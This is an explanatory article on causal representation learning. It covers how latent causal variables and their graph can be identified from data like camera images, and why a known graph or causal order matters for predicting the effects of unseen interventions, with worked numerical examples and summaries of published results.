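# Identifying causal variables, learning their causal graph, and predicting unseen interventions

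## What does it mean to identify causal variables, and to identify their graph?

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover hidden causal variables, and usually the causal relations among them, from high-dimensional data such as images or gene-expression readings. Classical causal inference starts with variables that have already been identified. For example, an economist who asks whether schooling raises wages already has data on both, and has to work out how one depends on the other. An image contains only pixel values, and researchers rarely want to study the effect of changing a single pixel.

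In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observed that most work on causality takes the variables as given, and proposed a research programme in which machines learn them from raw data. They were partly motivated by the problem of predicting the effects of interventions, which are actions that change some part of a system. A model that has learned only statistical associations predicts well while conditions stay as they were in training, but an intervention changes those conditions and can make the model's predictions badly wrong. A causal model is supposed to keep working because it represents which parts of the system the intervention changes and which it leaves alone.

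The programme tries to recover both the causal variables and the arrows between them. These two problems are easier to state with an example.

### A camera image and its hidden causes

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a light tunnel, which is a box containing a coloured light source, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters between them. Apart from flicker and sensor noise, the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B) and the angles of the two polarisers (θ₁ and θ₂) determine each photograph. A causal representation learning (CRL) method has to recover these five settings from the photographs. Unmeasured variables like these, which help to generate the data, are called latent variables.

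The mixing function f maps the latent variables V to the observation X, so X = f(V). In the tunnel, f is ordinary optics. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the LEDs, until the middle of the image overexposes. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where the constant β₀ accounts for the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. This dimming depends only on the difference between the two angles, so on its own it would allow many pairs of angles to produce the same image. Reflections off the polariser frames remove this ambiguity by forming a halo at the edge of the image that shows the angle of each filter. Different settings therefore give different images, and f can in principle be inverted. CRL theory ordinarily assumes that f is invertible, because no method can recover a quantity that leaves no trace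 in the data. It also tends to treat f as noise-free, although real cameras add noise.

The images contain the information needed to recover the settings, since an ordinary network that Gamella and colleagues trained with the true settings as labels reliably predicted all five from new images. CRL is hard because it has to work without those labels.

The five settings become a causal system when some of them depend on others. The tunnel's operators can choose these dependences because a computer controls every setting. Suppose they program three of the settings by the rules R := U₁, G := 0.5R + U₂ and θ₁ := 0.2G + U₃ (the coefficients are invented for illustration), where each U is an independent random number drawn for every photograph. The red light's setting then affects the green light's setting, which in turn affects the first polariser's.

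These rules form a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Vᵢ, and the noises Uᵢ are independent of one another. The sign ":=" marks a one-way assignment, so changing R changes G but not the other way round. The causal graph, which must contain no loops, has an arrow from every parent to its child. In this example it is R → G → θ₁.

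An SCM implies a way of splitting the joint distribution of the variables into pieces:

p(v₁, …, vₙ) = p(v₁ | pa₁) × p(v₂ | pa₂) × … × p(vₙ | paₙ).

For the three dials this is p(r) × p(g | r) × p(θ₁ | g). Each factor is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of one variable given its direct causes. Probability theory allows many other ways to split the same distribution, such as p(θ₁) × p(g | θ₁) × p(r | g), and they describe undisturbed data just as correctly. Unlike the others, the causal split has factors that match parts of the machine. Schölkopf and colleagues state this as a principle of independent mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Reprogramming the green dial, for example, replaces p(g | r) but does not change p(r) or p(θ₁ | g). In the reversed split, the same act may change every factor.

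The difference between perfect and imperfect interventions matters for nearly every theorem in the field. A perfect (or hard) intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it a new value or distribution, so p(g | r) becomes p̃(g). An imperfect (or soft) intervention changes the mechanism to some p̃(g | r) that may still depend on the causes. Schölkopf and colleagues use "perfect" only for fixing a variable at a constant, while later theoretical work also uses it for drawing the variable's value from a new distribution.

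Suppose the three noises average 100, 20 and 10. Then red averages 100, green averages 70, and the polariser averages 24 degrees. A perfect intervention that holds green at 150 raises the average angle to 40 degrees and leaves red's average at 100. An imperfect intervention that adds 30 to the green dial's noise raises green's average to 100 and the angle's to 30 degrees, but green still depends on red. Both interventions differ from selecting photographs in which green happens to be bright. Red tends to be bright in those photographs too, because it is one of the causes of green's brightness.

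None of these changes looks local in the photographs. Turning one polariser alters one mechanism but may darken almost every pixel. Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesised more generally that small changes in the world usually touch few causal mechanisms, even when they alter the raw data everywhere. Much of CRL is a search for coordinates in which the changes look small again.

### What "identifiable" means

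A method could find a set of hidden variables that reproduces every photograph perfectly but doesn't correspond to the dials. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, trace this difficulty to factor analysis, an old statistical technique that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Its model is x = Bz + ε, where x holds the measurements, z holds the factors, B is a matrix of weights and ε is noise. For any rotation matrix P, PPᵀ is the identity, so x also equals (BP)(Pᵀz) + ε. If the factors are independent standard Gaussians, the rotated factors Pᵀz have the same distribution as the originals, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

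In a simplified tunnel with a linear camera and independent Gaussian settings for red and green, one analyst could report the hidden variables as R and G, and another could report them as (R + G)/√2 and (R − G)/√2. Both answers would fit any number of photographs equally well, but only the first matches the variables that the dials control.

A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it. Full identifiability is too much to expect here, so theorems in CRL guarantee identification up to a named set of ambiguities. Some ambiguities are harmless. A photograph doesn't determine whether red should come first in the list of variables, or whether brightness should be on a linear or logarithmic scale. If a method relabels or rescales the variables, its decoder (the learned version of the mixing function) can undo the change when it maps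 them back to pixels.

When the mixing function is nonlinear and unknown, the number of harmful ambiguities grows. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve et al., 2023) describes one that affects the graph. A model can replace the three dials with their noises U₁, U₂ and U₃. Its decoder first runs the structural equations, which turn the noises into settings, and then applies the optics. The resulting images match the real ones exactly. But the noises are independent, so their graph has no arrows, while the true graph is a chain with two. A single set of photographs gives no reason to prefer either graph.

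Researchers address this problem by making stronger assumptions about the form of the model or by using richer data. The richer data are usually several datasets, called environments, that share the same optics but differ because someone intervened on the dials. In one of their tests, Gamella and colleagues collected 10,000 images in each of six environments, one with no intervention and five with an intervention on a different setting.

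The three dials show that some interventions help more than others. The imperfect intervention above only shifted U₂. To an analyst who mistakes the noises for the variables, this looks like a change to one coordinate, so the arrowless graph still fits. It no longer fits if we set green to random values unrelated to red. The analyst's second coordinate is G − 0.5R, so once G no longer depends on R, that coordinate varies with red. The two coordinates are then dependent, but the arrowless graph requires them to be independent.

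### Identifying the variables

Write Z₁, …, Zₙ for the coordinates that a method has learned. The usual standard of success is element-wise identification, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write in essentially this form:

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Vₖ), with k = π(j), for every j.

Here π is a permutation, a reshuffling of the indices, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single number. Each learned coordinate is a relabelled and perhaps stretched version of exactly one true variable, and no two coordinates share a variable. For example, the red and green brightnesses are identified if Z₁ is the cube of the green brightness and Z₂ is the logarithm of the red, but not if Z₁ is the sum of the two. Some theorems are stronger and leave only the order of the variables and the shift and scale of each one undetermined.

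Block identification is weaker. Let A be a group of true variables and B an equally large group of learned coordinates. The group is identified when

Z_B = Ψ(V_A)

for some invertible map Ψ. The learned block then carries all the information in the true block and none from outside it, but inside the block anything may be mixed with anything. A method might gather the three LED settings into one block of three coordinates and the two polariser angles into another. An engineer could use the first block to tell whether the colour had changed between two photographs, though not to turn up the red alone. When every block has size one, block identification becomes element-wise identification.

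### Identifying the graph

Graph identification requires the learned graph Ĝ to be isomorphic to the true graph G. That is, there has to be a one-to-one matching π between the nodes such that

Vᵢ → Vⱼ in G exactly when π(Vᵢ) → π(Vⱼ) in Ĝ.

A learned graph is isomorphic to the true graph if the two have the same arrows after the nodes are renamed. This requirement is weak on its own. Any two graphs with two nodes and one arrow are isomorphic, so a method that returned "Z₁ causes Z₂" would meet it for the pair R → G even if Z₁ were the angle of a polariser. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, therefore treat element-wise identification as a precondition, so every node of the learned graph must correspond to one true variable before it makes sense to ask about the arrows.

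The definition that von Kügelgen and colleagues give builds both demands into one statement. A solution is a pair (h, G′), where h is the encoder that maps images to learned coordinates and G′ is a graph over those coordinates. The truth is the pair (f⁻¹, G). The solution counts as correct if

(h, G′) = (P ∘ φ ∘ f⁻¹, π(G)),

where φ rescales each true variable separately, P reorders the results, and π(G) is the true graph with its nodes renamed in the same way. The whole force of the definition lies in the fact that one permutation has to serve for the variables and for the graph. Suppose the truth is R → G, and a method learns that Z₁ is a function of green, that Z₂ is a function of red, and that the graph is Z₁ → Z₂. Each variable has been found. The learned graph is isomorphic to the true one as a bare shape. Yet the solution fails, because under the matching that fits the variables the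 arrow runs from green to red.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain why they want to identify both the causal variables and their graph. The inverse of the mixing function maps an image to the causal variables, and the graph shows how to split their joint distribution into mechanisms.

Methods often recover less than the full graph. Some recover only the transitive closure, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects, directly or indirectly. For the three dials, this adds R → θ₁ to the chain, so the graph no longer shows that red affects the polariser only through green. Others recover only the Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The chain R → G → θ₁ is in the same class as the reversed chain θ₁ → G → R, because in both, red gives no further information about the angle once green is known. Undisturbed data on the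 dials would not distinguish the two chains without further assumptions, even if an analyst could read the dials directly.

Identifying even the equivalence class requires assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. This rules out exact cancellations. For example, if red also had a direct effect of −0.1 on the polariser angle, that effect would cancel the effect of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 that passes through green, and red and the angle would look unrelated despite the two causal routes between them.

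### Three kinds of unseen intervention, and a claim about graphs

One of the main reasons people want a causal representation is to predict what an intervention will do before anyone has tried it. An intervention can be "unseen" in several senses, which we can distinguish using the tunnel. Suppose the training data contain some photographs in which the operators set only red and others in which they set only green, at moderate levels.

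- **A new value or strength.** The operators set green far brighter than they ever did in training. The model has to extend what it learned about the polariser's response to green, and its decoder has to cope with overexposure it may never have met.
- **A new combination.** The operators set red and green together, having only ever set them one at a time.
- **A variable never targeted.** The operators take hold of the second polariser, which nobody touched during training.

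Yao and colleagues divide unseen interventions into two categories. The first covers new values and new combinations, which they report earlier methods, including that of von Kügelgen and colleagues, had handled successfully. The second covers interventions on variables that were never targeted. In the first version of their paper, from September 2024, they call generalisation to such variables "fundamentally impossible" outside special conditions, such as independence between the untouched variables and the rest.

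In the introduction to that version, Yao and colleagues also make a stronger claim about graphs. They argue that learning the graph needs causal assumptions that finding the variables does not, since properties that stay constant across datasets can be enough to identify the variables, whether or not an intervention produced them. They then describe graph learning as "essential for generalizing to unseen interventions". This claim about what a graph is useful for is much less clear than the one about which assumptions a proof needs, because "essential" might apply to all three kinds of intervention or only to some. The success with new values and combinations does not settle the question either, because the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues learns a graph along with the variables, and both could contribute to a good prediction.

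Yao and colleagues revised the paper in March 2025, and it appeared that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The new introduction still contrasts finding variables with finding graphs but drops the clause that calls graph learning essential. The revision also softens the verdict on never-targeted variables from impossible to "fundamentally challenging". Neither edit is a retraction, and the revised abstract still lists predicting the effect of new interventions as one of the tasks for causal representations.

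## Are the variables enough to predict a new intervention?

Suppose a CRL method has perfectly recovered two hidden variables, Z₁ and Z₂, and an engineer knows which real quantity each one represents and on what scale. She also has enough photographs to know the joint distribution of Z₁ and Z₂ exactly. She still can't predict from this information what will happen to Z₂ if someone sets Z₁ to 2. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

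### Three models of the same data

Let the two variables be jointly Gaussian with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. At least three causal models produce this distribution.

- Model A: Z₁ := N₁ and Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are independent noises with variance 1. The graph is Z₁ → Z₂.
- Model B: Z₂ is pure noise with variance 2, and Z₁ := 0.5·Z₂ + M, where M is independent noise with variance 0.5. The graph is Z₂ → Z₁.
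- Model C: a hidden common cause L has variance 1, and Z₁ := L while Z₂ := L + N₂. There is no arrow between Z₁ and Z₂.

In model A, Z₂ has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with Z₁ is the variance of Z₁, which is 1. In model B, Z₁ has variance 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The calculation for model C is the same as for model A, with L in place of Z₁. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so no amount of data collected without intervening can distinguish the three models, even though they predict different effects of interventions.

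| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Z₂ in cases where Z₁ happens to be 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of Z₂ after someone sets Z₁ to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of Z₁ in cases where Z₂ happens to be 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of Z₁ after someone sets Z₂ to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Model C, Z₁ and Z₂ have a common cause, as when temperature both moves a thermometer's needle (Z₁) and expands a nearby steel rail (Z₂). The needle's position predicts the rail's length well, but bending the needle does not lengthen the rail.

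Running one experiment doesn't fully solve the engineer's problem. Suppose she sets Z₁ to various values and finds that Z₂ keeps its mean of 0 and its variance of 2, which rules out model A. Models B and C both still fit the undisturbed data and the experiments on Z₁, but they give different answers (1 and 0) for an intervention on Z₂. If she had good reason to exclude hidden common causes, she could rule out model C too, and would then know the effect of setting Z₂ before anyone had tried it.

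### The causal hierarchy theorem

The engineer's difficulty also arises with variables that aren't Gaussian. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions about a system into three layers. Layer 1 covers associations in undisturbed data, layer 2 covers the effects of interventions, and layer 3 covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died would have survived without the drug. For a given SCM, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every SCM over the same observed variables that matches the given SCM on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The lower-layer data would then be enough to answer every higher-layer question.

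Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the layers almost never collapse. The SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Layers 1 and 2 never collapse, because for every SCM there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the part about layers 1 and 2 by constructing the rival model. If the variables show any dependence, one can replace all the arrows between them with a single hidden cause, much as in model C. If they show none, one can add an effect that doesn't show up in undisturbed data. For example, suppose two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, determine a treatment X and a recovery Y. In one model, X copies U₁ and Y copies U₂, so treatment has no effect. In the rival model, X is 1 when the coins match,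 and Y copies U₁ except that it is also 1 when X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. This exception never occurs without intervention, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ. X and Y therefore look like independent coin flips in both models. But in the rival model, treating everybody raises the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but it needs assumptions that the data can't supply. The usual response, described in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), is to consider only a smaller class of causal models and justify the restriction with background knowledge. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) defines an effect as identified within such a class if every model in the class that fits the observed distribution gives the same value for the effect. In the engineer's case, the effect of Z₁ on Z₂ is unidentified in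 a class that contains models A and B, but identified in a class that allows only the graph Z₁ → Z₂.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) constructs a family of systems that we can picture as m switches, m lamps and one master coin. Every switch copies the coin. A lamp is on when the coin shows 1 and all the switches wired to that lamp are on. Without intervention, all 2m + 1 variables always agree, whatever the wiring. There are 2^(m²) possible wirings, so observational data leaves m² bits of information about the wiring undetermined. Even with unlimited observational data, an analyst has at most one chance in 2^(m²) of stating all the single-variable effects correctly, which is about one in 34 million for five switches.

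Experiments reveal the wiring slowly. Forcing one switch off shows which lamps depend on it but gives no information about the other switches, so if the operators test every switch except one, the wiring of the last is as uncertain as it was at the start. Emadi proves that m experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Emadi designed the family to be as bad as possible, and the structure of real systems is unlikely to be so hard to find. But the example shows that what is learned from intervening on some variables need not apply to the rest.

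### What a known graph adds

A causal graph closes much of this gap because it shows which parts of the undisturbed distribution will survive an intervention. Setting the variable Vₖ to a value v* replaces one mechanism in the product that makes up the joint distribution. The old mechanism of Vₖ drops out, and the others stay as they were:

p(v₁, …, vₙ | do(Vₖ = v*)) = ∏ p(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all i ≠ k, evaluated at vₖ = v*.

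Any outcome in which vₖ differs from v* has probability zero. Pearl's notation do(Vₖ = v*) means that someone set Vₖ to v*, rather than that Vₖ happened to take that value. The formula is called the truncated factorisation, though some statisticians call it the g-formula or the manipulated density.

The same step covers other kinds of intervention. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) describes a version in which the experimenter draws the variable's value at random, so a new density replaces the deleted factor. Intervening on several variables at once removes the old factor for each of them. An imperfect intervention replaces the old mechanism with an altered one. In every version, the experimenter has to specify the new factor. If a drug alters a gene's activity in an unknown way, we can use the formula to work out the consequences of a proposed alteration, but not to find out what the drug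 does to the gene.

Every factor left on the right-hand side comes from undisturbed data. Schott (2026) concludes in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* that the causal graph and the full joint distribution together identify all the interventional distributions, provided that the model has independent noises and no unmeasured variables. So the only other thing the engineer needs is the graph. If the graph is Z₁ → Z₂, the factors are p(z₁) and p(z₂ | z₁). Setting Z₁ to 2 deletes p(z₁) and leaves p(z₂ | z₁ = 2), which has mean 2. If the graph is Z₂ → Z₁, the factors are p(z₂) and p(z₁ | z₂), and the same intervention deletes p(z₁ | z₂) and leaves p(z₂), which has mean 0. She estimates both means from the same photographs, and the graph determines which one to use.

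The method also works for a variable that nobody has ever targeted. Suppose that the operators of the light tunnel, with its chain R → G → θ₁, have only let the program run. To predict the effect of holding green at 150, we delete p(g | r) and keep p(r) × p(θ₁ | g = 150). This predicts an average polariser angle of 40 degrees, the same as when we ran the program's equations directly. This time, we needed only the graph, the undisturbed distribution and enough data at that level of green.

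The prediction depends on modularity, the assumption that a variable responds to given values of its parents in the same way whether those values arose naturally or somebody set them. Bareinboim and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows have causal meaning. Two graphs can describe undisturbed data equally well but imply different modularity conditions.

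A Markov equivalence class is therefore not enough to predict a new intervention. Ni works through a linear chain X → Y → W with Gaussian noise, where the effect of X on Y has strength b and the effect of Y on W has strength c. Three graphs fit its distribution equally well: the chain, the reversed chain, and a fork in which Y causes both X and W. Raising X by one unit raises W by bc if the chain is correct, but does not change W if either of the other graphs is correct. With the tunnel's coefficients, bc is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so turning up the red by 10 will move the polariser by one degree or not at all, depending on the graph.

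These successes seem to conflict with the early conclusion of Yao and colleagues that predicting interventions on never-targeted variables is impossible outside special conditions, but the disagreement is mostly about what is assumed to be known. The truncated factorisation starts from known variables and a known graph, whereas a CRL method has to learn both, often from interventions on every variable. For example, the main theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues for more than two variables requires data from two distinct perfect interventions on each one. Under that condition, every variable has already been targeted. The factorisation is more useful for predicting the effects of new intervention values and combinations, and when the graph or the variables come from another source.

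Hidden common causes are the most serious threat to the formula. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) notes that the factorisation includes every variable in the graph, even latent ones, while the analyst has only the distribution of the observed variables. In model C, the full formula correctly predicts the result of setting Z₁, because it leaves p(l) × p(z₂ | l), under which Z₂ has mean 0. But the engineer can't estimate p(z₂ | l) if her method didn't find L.

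Even a graph that includes the hidden cause may not be enough to predict an intervention's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models of a binary cause X and effect Y that have the same joint distribution and the same graph, in which X affects Y and the two also share a hidden cause. When X is set to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other. Some effects can still be identified despite hidden causes, and Schott notes that a complete algorithm exists for deciding which. In Schott's main example, a study of influenza vaccination, people's general health awareness affects both whether they get vaccinated and whether they end up in hospital. The effect of vaccination cannot be identified until the researchers add proxy measurements of health awareness and make further assumptions about them.

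### How much of the graph is needed?

With hidden common causes excluded, prediction needs less than the exact graph. It is enough to know a causal order, which is a list of the variables in which every cause comes before its effects. Suppose that V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ is such a list, and that we treat every earlier variable as a parent of every later one. Once we know the true parents of Vᵢ, the other earlier variables carry no further information about it, so

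p(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁) = p(vᵢ | paᵢ).

If a graph contains all the true arrows plus extra ones that respect the causal order, each of its factors equals the corresponding factor in the true graph, so the truncated factorisation gives the same prediction. Each extra arrow makes the model estimate a dependence whose true strength is zero, which reduces statistical precision somewhat but causes no error if the conditional distributions are exact. Recovering only the transitive closure is therefore enough to predict interventions, because the closure is a graph of this kind.

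Emadi's results support the view that knowing the causal order is crucial. For binary variables with independent noises, where every combination of values has positive probability, knowing the graph reduces the missing information to a constant number of bits, however many variables there are. If the graph is unknown but faithfulness holds, the missing information is at most about log₂(n!) bits, the number needed to identify one of the n! possible orderings (about 22 bits for ten variables). The bound is tight in the worst case, because a typical distribution of this kind fits a fully connected graph in any of the n! orders, and each order implies a different set of effects.

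A missing arrow is more harmful than an extra one. Take three variables with independent unit noises:

Z₁ := N₁, Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂, Z₃ := Z₁ + Z₂ + N₃.

If someone sets Z₂ to 2, Z₁ still averages 0, so Z₃ averages 0 + 2 = 2. Suppose an analyst has the correct order but has dropped the arrow Z₁ → Z₃. The model then uses p(z₃ | z₂) as the mechanism of Z₃. In undisturbed data, Z₁ tends to be high when Z₂ is high, and its mean given Z₂ is Z₂/2. The fitted mean of Z₃ is therefore 1.5 × Z₂, and the model predicts 3. This is too high because the fitted effect of Z₂ includes some of the influence of Z₁, and Z₁ no longer varies with Z₂ when someone sets Z₂ directly.

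The analyst could have caught this mistake without an experiment. The pruned graph implies that Z₁ and Z₃ are independent once Z₂ is known, but in the data they are still dependent. A fully connected graph in the wrong order is harder to catch, because it implies no independences that could be checked against observational data.

### Counting wrong predictions

Counting wrong arrows is a poor way to score a graph when errors differ so much in their consequences. The usual count is the structural Hamming distance, the number of pairs of variables whose arrow is missing, extra or reversed. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposes counting wrong predictions instead. The structural intervention distance is the number of ordered pairs of variables (i, j) for which the estimated graph gives the wrong effect on Vⱼ of setting Vᵢ, for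 at least one distribution compatible with the true graph. It can range from 0 to n(n − 1) for n variables.

Peters and Bühlmann's first example has five variables. X₁ causes X₂, and both cause Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One estimated graph adds a false arrow from Y₁ to Y₂, and another reverses the arrow between X₁ and X₂. Each has one wrong arrow, but the structural intervention distance is 0 for the added arrow and 8 for the reversed one, out of a possible 20. The graph with the reversed arrow gives wrong effects of X₁ and X₂ on each other and on all three Ys. Peters and Bühlmann prove that the distance is zero exactly when the estimate contains every true arrow. With n variables, an estimate can therefore have as many as n(n − 1)/2 false arrows and still get every effect right. A single wrong arrow can also make up to 2(n − 1) effects wrong.

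The two measures also rank learning methods differently. In simulations with 40 variables and 100 data points, the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from tests of conditional independence, ranked best on wrong arrows and worst on wrong predictions. PC returns an equivalence class of graphs, so Peters and Bühlmann scored the best and the worst graph in each class. With five variables and 100 data points, the worst graph made more wrong predictions than a randomly generated graph in 77 of 100 trials, but the random graph beat PC on wrong arrows in only 8. Peters and Bühlmann took this as a sign that PC is better at finding which variables are linked than at finding the direction of the link. In the example of the three dials, reversing the direction of every link in the true chain raises the distance from 0 to the maximum of 6, yet both chains are in the same equivalence class.

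The structural intervention distance covers only interventions on one variable at a time, assumes no hidden variables, and counts a tiny error in an effect the same as a huge one. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) addresses the last problem by replacing the yes-or-no score for each pair of variables with a distance estimated from the data.

The score also depends on how one computes the effects. Peters and Bühlmann use parent adjustment, which estimates how Vⱼ depends on Vᵢ and the parents of Vᵢ, then averages over the natural distribution of those parents. In the missing-arrow example, this gives the correct effect of Z₂ on Z₃, which is 2, because the pruned graph still lists Z₁ as a parent of Z₂. But it also implies that setting Z₃ to 2 moves the mean of Z₁ to 2/3, when Z₃ affects nothing, so the pruned graph's structural intervention distance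 is 1. A generative model that fits one factor per variable in the pruned graph and multiplies them correctly predicts that Z₃ affects nothing, but it gets the effects of Z₁ and Z₂ on Z₃ wrong. Since CRL methods usually train generative models, the structural intervention distance of a learned graph may not match the errors that the trained model makes.

### Predicting from a known order

Normalizing flows offer a practical way to test how well we can predict interventions from a causal order. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that converts data into simple random noise and, run backwards, generates new data. In an autoregressive flow, the variables have a fixed order, and the noise for each variable depends only on that variable and the ones before it. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) points out that this has the same form as an SCM with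 a known causal order, and uses such flows to predict interventions.

*Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) extended the idea to a much wider class of SCMs. It assumes that the causal order is known, that there are no loops or hidden common causes, and that the equations are smooth and invertible. If a flow with the correct order matches the observational distribution exactly, each of its noises is a rescaled version of one true noise. This also recovers the graph, since for each variable the trained network must depend on the true parents and on no other variables. To simulate an intervention, the method converts a data point into noises, sets the chosen variable to its new value, adjusts that variable's own noise so that the network reproduces this value, and regenerates everything downstream with the other noises unchanged.

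With finite data, the full graph still helped. Javaloy and colleagues built the true graph into their flow and compared it with two other models. The flow of Khemakhem and colleagues was given only the causal order, and VACA, an earlier graph neural network, was given the graph. The table gives each model's average error in predicting the effects of interventions on three simulated systems (lower is better).

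| Simulated system | Causal flow (graph) | Khemakhem and colleagues' flow (order) | VACA (graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, densely connected | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4.78 |
| 4 variables, built to show Simpson's paradox | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 9 variables in two chains with shared ends | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

In the three-variable system, a causal order already gives nearly all the information in the graph, and the two flows perform equally well. In the sparser systems, the flow with the graph does better, although both flows fit the observational data equally well. The graph may not explain all of this difference, because the best versions of the order-only flow generally had more layers. However, when Javaloy and colleagues varied the design of their own flow in a separate test on a four-variable chain, building in the graph made its estimates of effects significantly more accurate. VACA's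 results show that a correct graph helps little if the model fits the conditional distributions badly, since VACA was also far worse than the flows at matching the observational data.

### Values that the data never reached

All these results assume that the analyst knows each conditional distribution wherever the formula needs it. The graph specifies which factors to multiply, but not their values where there are no data.

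Statisticians call the relevant condition positivity or overlap. In medicine, it fails when some group of patients never receives a treatment. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) raises this problem for the truncated factorisation. Javaloy and colleagues build the condition into their method by defining an intervention only for values that have positive density in the original system.

Even a correct graph may not be enough to predict an intervention if some combinations of values never occur in the data. Suppose R is a fair coin, A copies R, and B depends on both. In one model B is "R and A", and in another it is "R or A". Both models have the same graph, and in undisturbed data all three variables always agree. If someone sets A to 0, B is always 0 in the first model but still equals R in the second. Predicting the result requires the distribution of B when R is 1 and A is 0, which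 the undisturbed data can't provide because that combination never occurs.

Continuous variables have the same problem in a less visible form. A Gaussian variable has positive density everywhere, so the engineer's Z₁ formally satisfies the condition at any value. But among 10,000 photographs, she can expect about 230 with Z₁ above 2 and almost certainly none with Z₁ above 6. Suppose the tunnel's polariser has a mechanical stop at 45 degrees. As long as green stays well below 175, photographs of the tunnel look the same with or without the stop. If the operators set green to 400, the average angle is 45 degrees with the stop and 90 without it. The graph R → G → θ₁ is correct in both cases. To choose between the two predictions, the analyst has to assume something about the shape of the mechanism, such as that it is linear.

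Extra arrows can also cause errors when the training data have limited support. Suppose that red in the tunnel has a standard deviation of 20 and the noise in the green dial has a standard deviation of 1, so that green follows red closely. Photographs with green near 85 are fairly common, and in nearly all of them red is close to 130. Now the operators hold green at 85 while red goes on varying around 100. The true graph requires only p(θ₁ | g = 85), which the photographs supply, and the predicted mean of 27 degrees is correct. A model with a superfluous arrow R → θ₁ requires p(θ₁ | r = 100, g = 85), and no photograph comes near that pair of values. An exact conditional distribution would ignore red, but these photographs don't constrain a neural network to do so. Sparse graphs therefore have an advantage that the argument from causal order misses, because each absent arrow lets a model combine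 values that never occurred together.

This justification does not extend to the decoder. The engineer usually wants to predict an image, and the pixels may depend on all the latent variables at once. Even if her model gives the right joint distribution of red, green and the polariser angle after the intervention, its decoder was never trained to render green at 85 with red at 100. The arrows among the latent variables contain no information about the camera, so predicting the image accurately requires either photographs that cover the new settings or an assumption about the decoder's form, such as that the image is a sum of separate contributions from each variable.

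## Can the variables be found without causal assumptions?

The engineer in the last section already had her variables. Many theorems about finding causal variables assume data from interventions, but Yao and colleagues argue that the proofs rely mainly on properties that the interventions leave unchanged, and that other kinds of data can also provide such unchanged properties.

### Two pairs of sensors

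Suppose a greenhouse has four sensors, and nobody knows how any of them converts conditions into readings. Sensors 1 and 2 both respond to the air temperature Z₁, and each also responds to its own disturbance, such as dust or a failing battery. Sensors 3 and 4 likewise both respond to the humidity Z₂ and to their own disturbances. Researchers call such data multiview because several observations of the same moment depend on overlapping sets of latent variables.

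An analyst trains one network on sensor 1 and another on sensor 2, each with a single output, and requires the two outputs to agree at every moment. If the first network outputs Z₁ + 0.1·D₁, where D₁ is the disturbance at sensor 1, the outputs will sometimes disagree, because D₁ can change while everything that affects sensor 2 stays the same. The outputs can always agree only if neither depends on the disturbances.

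Agreement alone would also allow both networks to always output zero. The analyst therefore also requires the outputs to keep as much information as they can. Only invertible functions of the temperature, such as the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, meet both requirements. Sensors 3 and 4 yield the humidity in the same way, so both variables are identified element-wise.

This argument does not use any causal relation between temperature and humidity. The arrow runs from Z₁ to Z₂ if the heaters dry the air, and from Z₂ to Z₁ if a misting system cools the greenhouse. Like models A and B in the last section, these two cases can have the same joint distribution. The sensors would then produce the same data in both, and the networks would learn the same outputs, which would be correct either way. But the data would contain no information about the direction of the arrow, which the analyst needs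 in order to predict how turning up the heating affects the humidity.

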